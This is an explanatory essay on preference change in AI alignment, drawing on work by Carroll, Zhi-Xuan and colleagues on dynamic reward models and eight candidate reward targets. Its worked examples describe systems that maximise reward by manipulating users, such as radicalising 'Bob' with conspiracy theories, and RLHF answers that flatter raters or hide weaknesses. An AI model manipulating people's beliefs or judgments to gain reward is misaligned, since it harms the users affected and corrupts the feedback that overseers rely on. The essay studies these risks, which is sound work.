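Perhaps the developer should aim for what the rater would choose if she knew more and thought longer, rather than for either month's judgment. If she missed the joke about the fish's memory in January and understood it by June, her June choice should count for more because it corrects a mistake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, regard such informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change because they have learned something. It doesn't help when values change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, because neither view is then better informed.

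Nobody can collect the reflective view directly either. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer would have to be omniscient. A developer could try to infer the view by modelling the rater's mistakes and correcting for them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour alone doesn't determine which part of a choice reflects a preference and which part is a mistake, even if we favour simple explanations. For example, a person who always does what she likes least would behave exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always does what she likes best.

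The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is always a true preference to recover from people's inconsistent choices. In 2016, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that economists who try to correct people's choices imagine a rational agent inside each person, with wishes that faulty psychology distorts. The three found no good psychological reason to believe in this agent. Suppose a rater tends to pick whichever poem she reads first. She may do so without misunderstanding anything or reasoning badly, so her preference might still depend on the order after her errors are removed. Sugden would rather give people opportunities to choose what they want at the time. A chatbot could follow this advice by offering both poems.

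The strongest reply to Sugden is that some errors are easy to recognise without a complete theory of the person. A rater who clicked the wrong button or believed a false claim would usually accept the correction, and making it doesn't require a true ranking of every pair of poems. A developer training one model for many people also can't leave every decision to the user, because the model has to write something before anyone can choose.

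### The view after the outcome

Suppose the rater reads poem A aloud at a child's birthday party and the children love it. Her opinion of the poem now reflects evidence she didn't have in January or June. For advice, the judgment people make after using it is often the best evidence of quality, as with the realtor who learned from a colleague that ChatGPT had described a repealed policy.

But she learns about only one poem this way. The children might have liked B even more, or they might have been in the mood to laugh at anything. A developer could reduce the effect of luck by comparing results across many parties. It is harder to remove the system's effect on the person judging it, because by the end the system has had the most time to influence her.

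### When the system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues describe this problem with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a situation $s$, actions $a$ that a system can take, probabilities for what happens next, and one reward function that scores each step. Their version adds the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the situation and the state of mind:

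$$(s_t, \theta_t) \xrightarrow{\;a_t\;} (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

Every state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which can score any step, including one that happens when the person is in a different state of mind. For example, a rater's reward function in January can score the poems she reads in June, and vice versa.

One could instead make $\theta$ part of the situation and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this doesn't settle which moment's view should be used to score a step. The most natural reading is to score each step by the person's view at the time, but that is only one possible answer.

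In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to his original views. With his original views, Bob gives a step a score of −100 if the system shows him a conspiracy theory and 10 if it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives the same actions scores of 100 and −100.

Suppose Bob scores each of three steps as it happens, and the system maximises the total. Doing nothing scores 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the highest average reward after the change exceeds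 the highest average without it by some margin, every optimal strategy changes the person if there are enough steps.

Shortening the period doesn't always help. Clickbait gets more attention now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust.

### Eight targets and what they reward

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose view should count. The table applies them to Bob, starting with his original views, and to Derek, a character they adapt from Parfit's poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then come to dislike life as a poet.

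| Target | Whose view scores each step | What the system does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Pushes him towards poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
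| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system must not alter how they change | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Privileged reward | A view that the developer considers correct | Depends on the view | Depends on the view |
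| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to manipulate people. The system gains from changing Bob even if the process lasts a single step, because the new Bob scores that step at 100. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading all of it. An answer that flatters the rater or hides its weaknesses can then win the comparison by affecting her judgment. The resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions, and RLHF instead resembles myopic reward if we treat a whole answer as one step.

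Initial reward seems safer, because the system gains nothing by changing the view used to score it. It protects Bob's original views, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has an incentive to keep him one. Retraining may not help, because he would ask for more of the same. Initial reward can even push people away from the view it follows. The ambitious Derek scores a life of poetry highly, so the system encourages it, and he becomes someone who dislikes every day of it. Similarly, a rater might ask for hundreds of couplets in January, and reading them could make her prefer B by June.

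The constrained target and ParetoUD left both men alone, but they also rule out many useful changes. Under the constrained target, a tutor couldn't give a student an interest that she wouldn't have developed anyway. ParetoUD allows a strategy $\pi$ only if every reachable state of mind expects it to do at least as well as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

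Among the strategies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other strategy beats by one view without being worse by another. Suppose the rater's chatbot will keep writing poems like A unless the developer intervenes. Switching to B would be worse by her January view, so ParetoUD forbids the switch, but it would allow a new poem C that both views rate above A. In many cases no such option exists, and the system can do nothing.

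These examples are small and invented, and their results depend on the numbers chosen. They show that each target can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. A chatbot also rarely has an obvious way to do nothing, because any poem it writes may affect the reader's taste, and a refusal may affect her too.

### Identical numbers, different verdicts

One could defend real-time reward by arguing that Bob may be better off overall if his later enjoyment is as real as his earlier horror. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add scores over time and compare them between different selves. The defense also assumes that the scores are honest. If the original Bob knew how the system used his answers, he could score conspiracy theories at −10,000 to prevent the change. The later Bob could raise his own scores in response, and nothing in the rule would stop the two from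 escalating indefinitely.

They present a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. After exercising, she feels energetic and wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

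The developer would solve these two examples by adding the relevant facts that the numbers leave out, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true and whether exercise is good for Diana. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact for a system that deals with hobbies, politics and travel at once. Standard preference data are even less informative than their examples. A stored comparison doesn't record why the rater chose B, so a change like Bob's looks the same in the data as one like Diana's.

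### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

Keswani and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's judgment, such as those that come from experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or inattention. If the rater learned to appreciate loose rhyme after January, the developer should follow her June judgments. But her January judgments are the better guide if she preferred B in June only because she made those comparisons at the end of long shifts.

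This is hard to apply to the kidney raters who came to rely on fewer features, since they may have been tired or surer of what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues also see two possibilities for raters who kept using many features and answered inconsistently. If their preferences are still forming, researchers should show them more cases and wait. If they weigh each case afresh because so much is at stake, the system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them. Choices alone don't show which description fits.

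They therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. This could help, but Wu's participants often justified choices they hadn't made. An experiment could sometimes give better evidence. If the rater returns to A after a few days' rest, tiredness probably explains her judgment in June. If she still prefers B, the developer can rule out tiredness.

Knowing what caused a change in preference may still not settle whether the change is legitimate. Suppose the rater came to prefer B because the chatbot gave her nothing but loose verse for months. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on people who adapt their preferences to what is available to them, sometimes under oppressive conditions. Yet a good literature course also changes students' tastes by choosing what they read. The developer could ask the rater whether she approves of how she changed, but she might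 answer differently in June than she would have in January. Carroll and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which Alice happily eats fast food after her assistant has soothed her worries about her health, though she would have been horrified by this before.

This disagreement limits the distinction but doesn't make it useless. Both selves would probably reject a choice made from exhaustion and accept the correction of a factual error, so a developer can handle those cases with some confidence. The hard cases arise when each self approves of her own view and rejects the other's.

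### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant, and that it should instead meet the standards of its role, as agreed by the people it affects. In their view, RLHF already works this way to some extent. When developers ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, the raters apply a standard rather than report what they would like for themselves, so their choices are evidence about how to meet that standard.

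This can make some preference changes irrelevant. Suppose the task is to choose a cheerful poem for a seven-year-old's birthday card. The rater may have tired of couplets by June and still judge that A suits the child better. Her answer would change only if the developer had asked which poem she liked rather than which suited the card.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, when preferences do matter, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants. It helps her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and leaves the decision to her. It also lets her values develop without manipulating her, and respects other people's interests. Such an assistant might notice that the rater has moved from A to B, offer her both styles and ask which she wants today. It wouldn't need to decide whether her choice in January or in June reflects her true taste.

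However, these norms don't remove the earlier difficulties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to allow acceptable kinds of value change, which again requires someone to say which kinds are acceptable. The Chatbot Arena votes suggest that people's standards shift, and a society's idea of a good assistant may change too. Developers who learn the standard from raters' judgments therefore have to decide whose judgments to use and when to collect them again.

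Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people can discuss and revise a public standard in a way they can't with a reward model fitted to thousands of private choices. They leave society to decide what the standard should be, and accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. When someone wants a poem to enjoy, the assistant's role requires it to ask her which poem she likes and respect her answer, but only she can give that answer.
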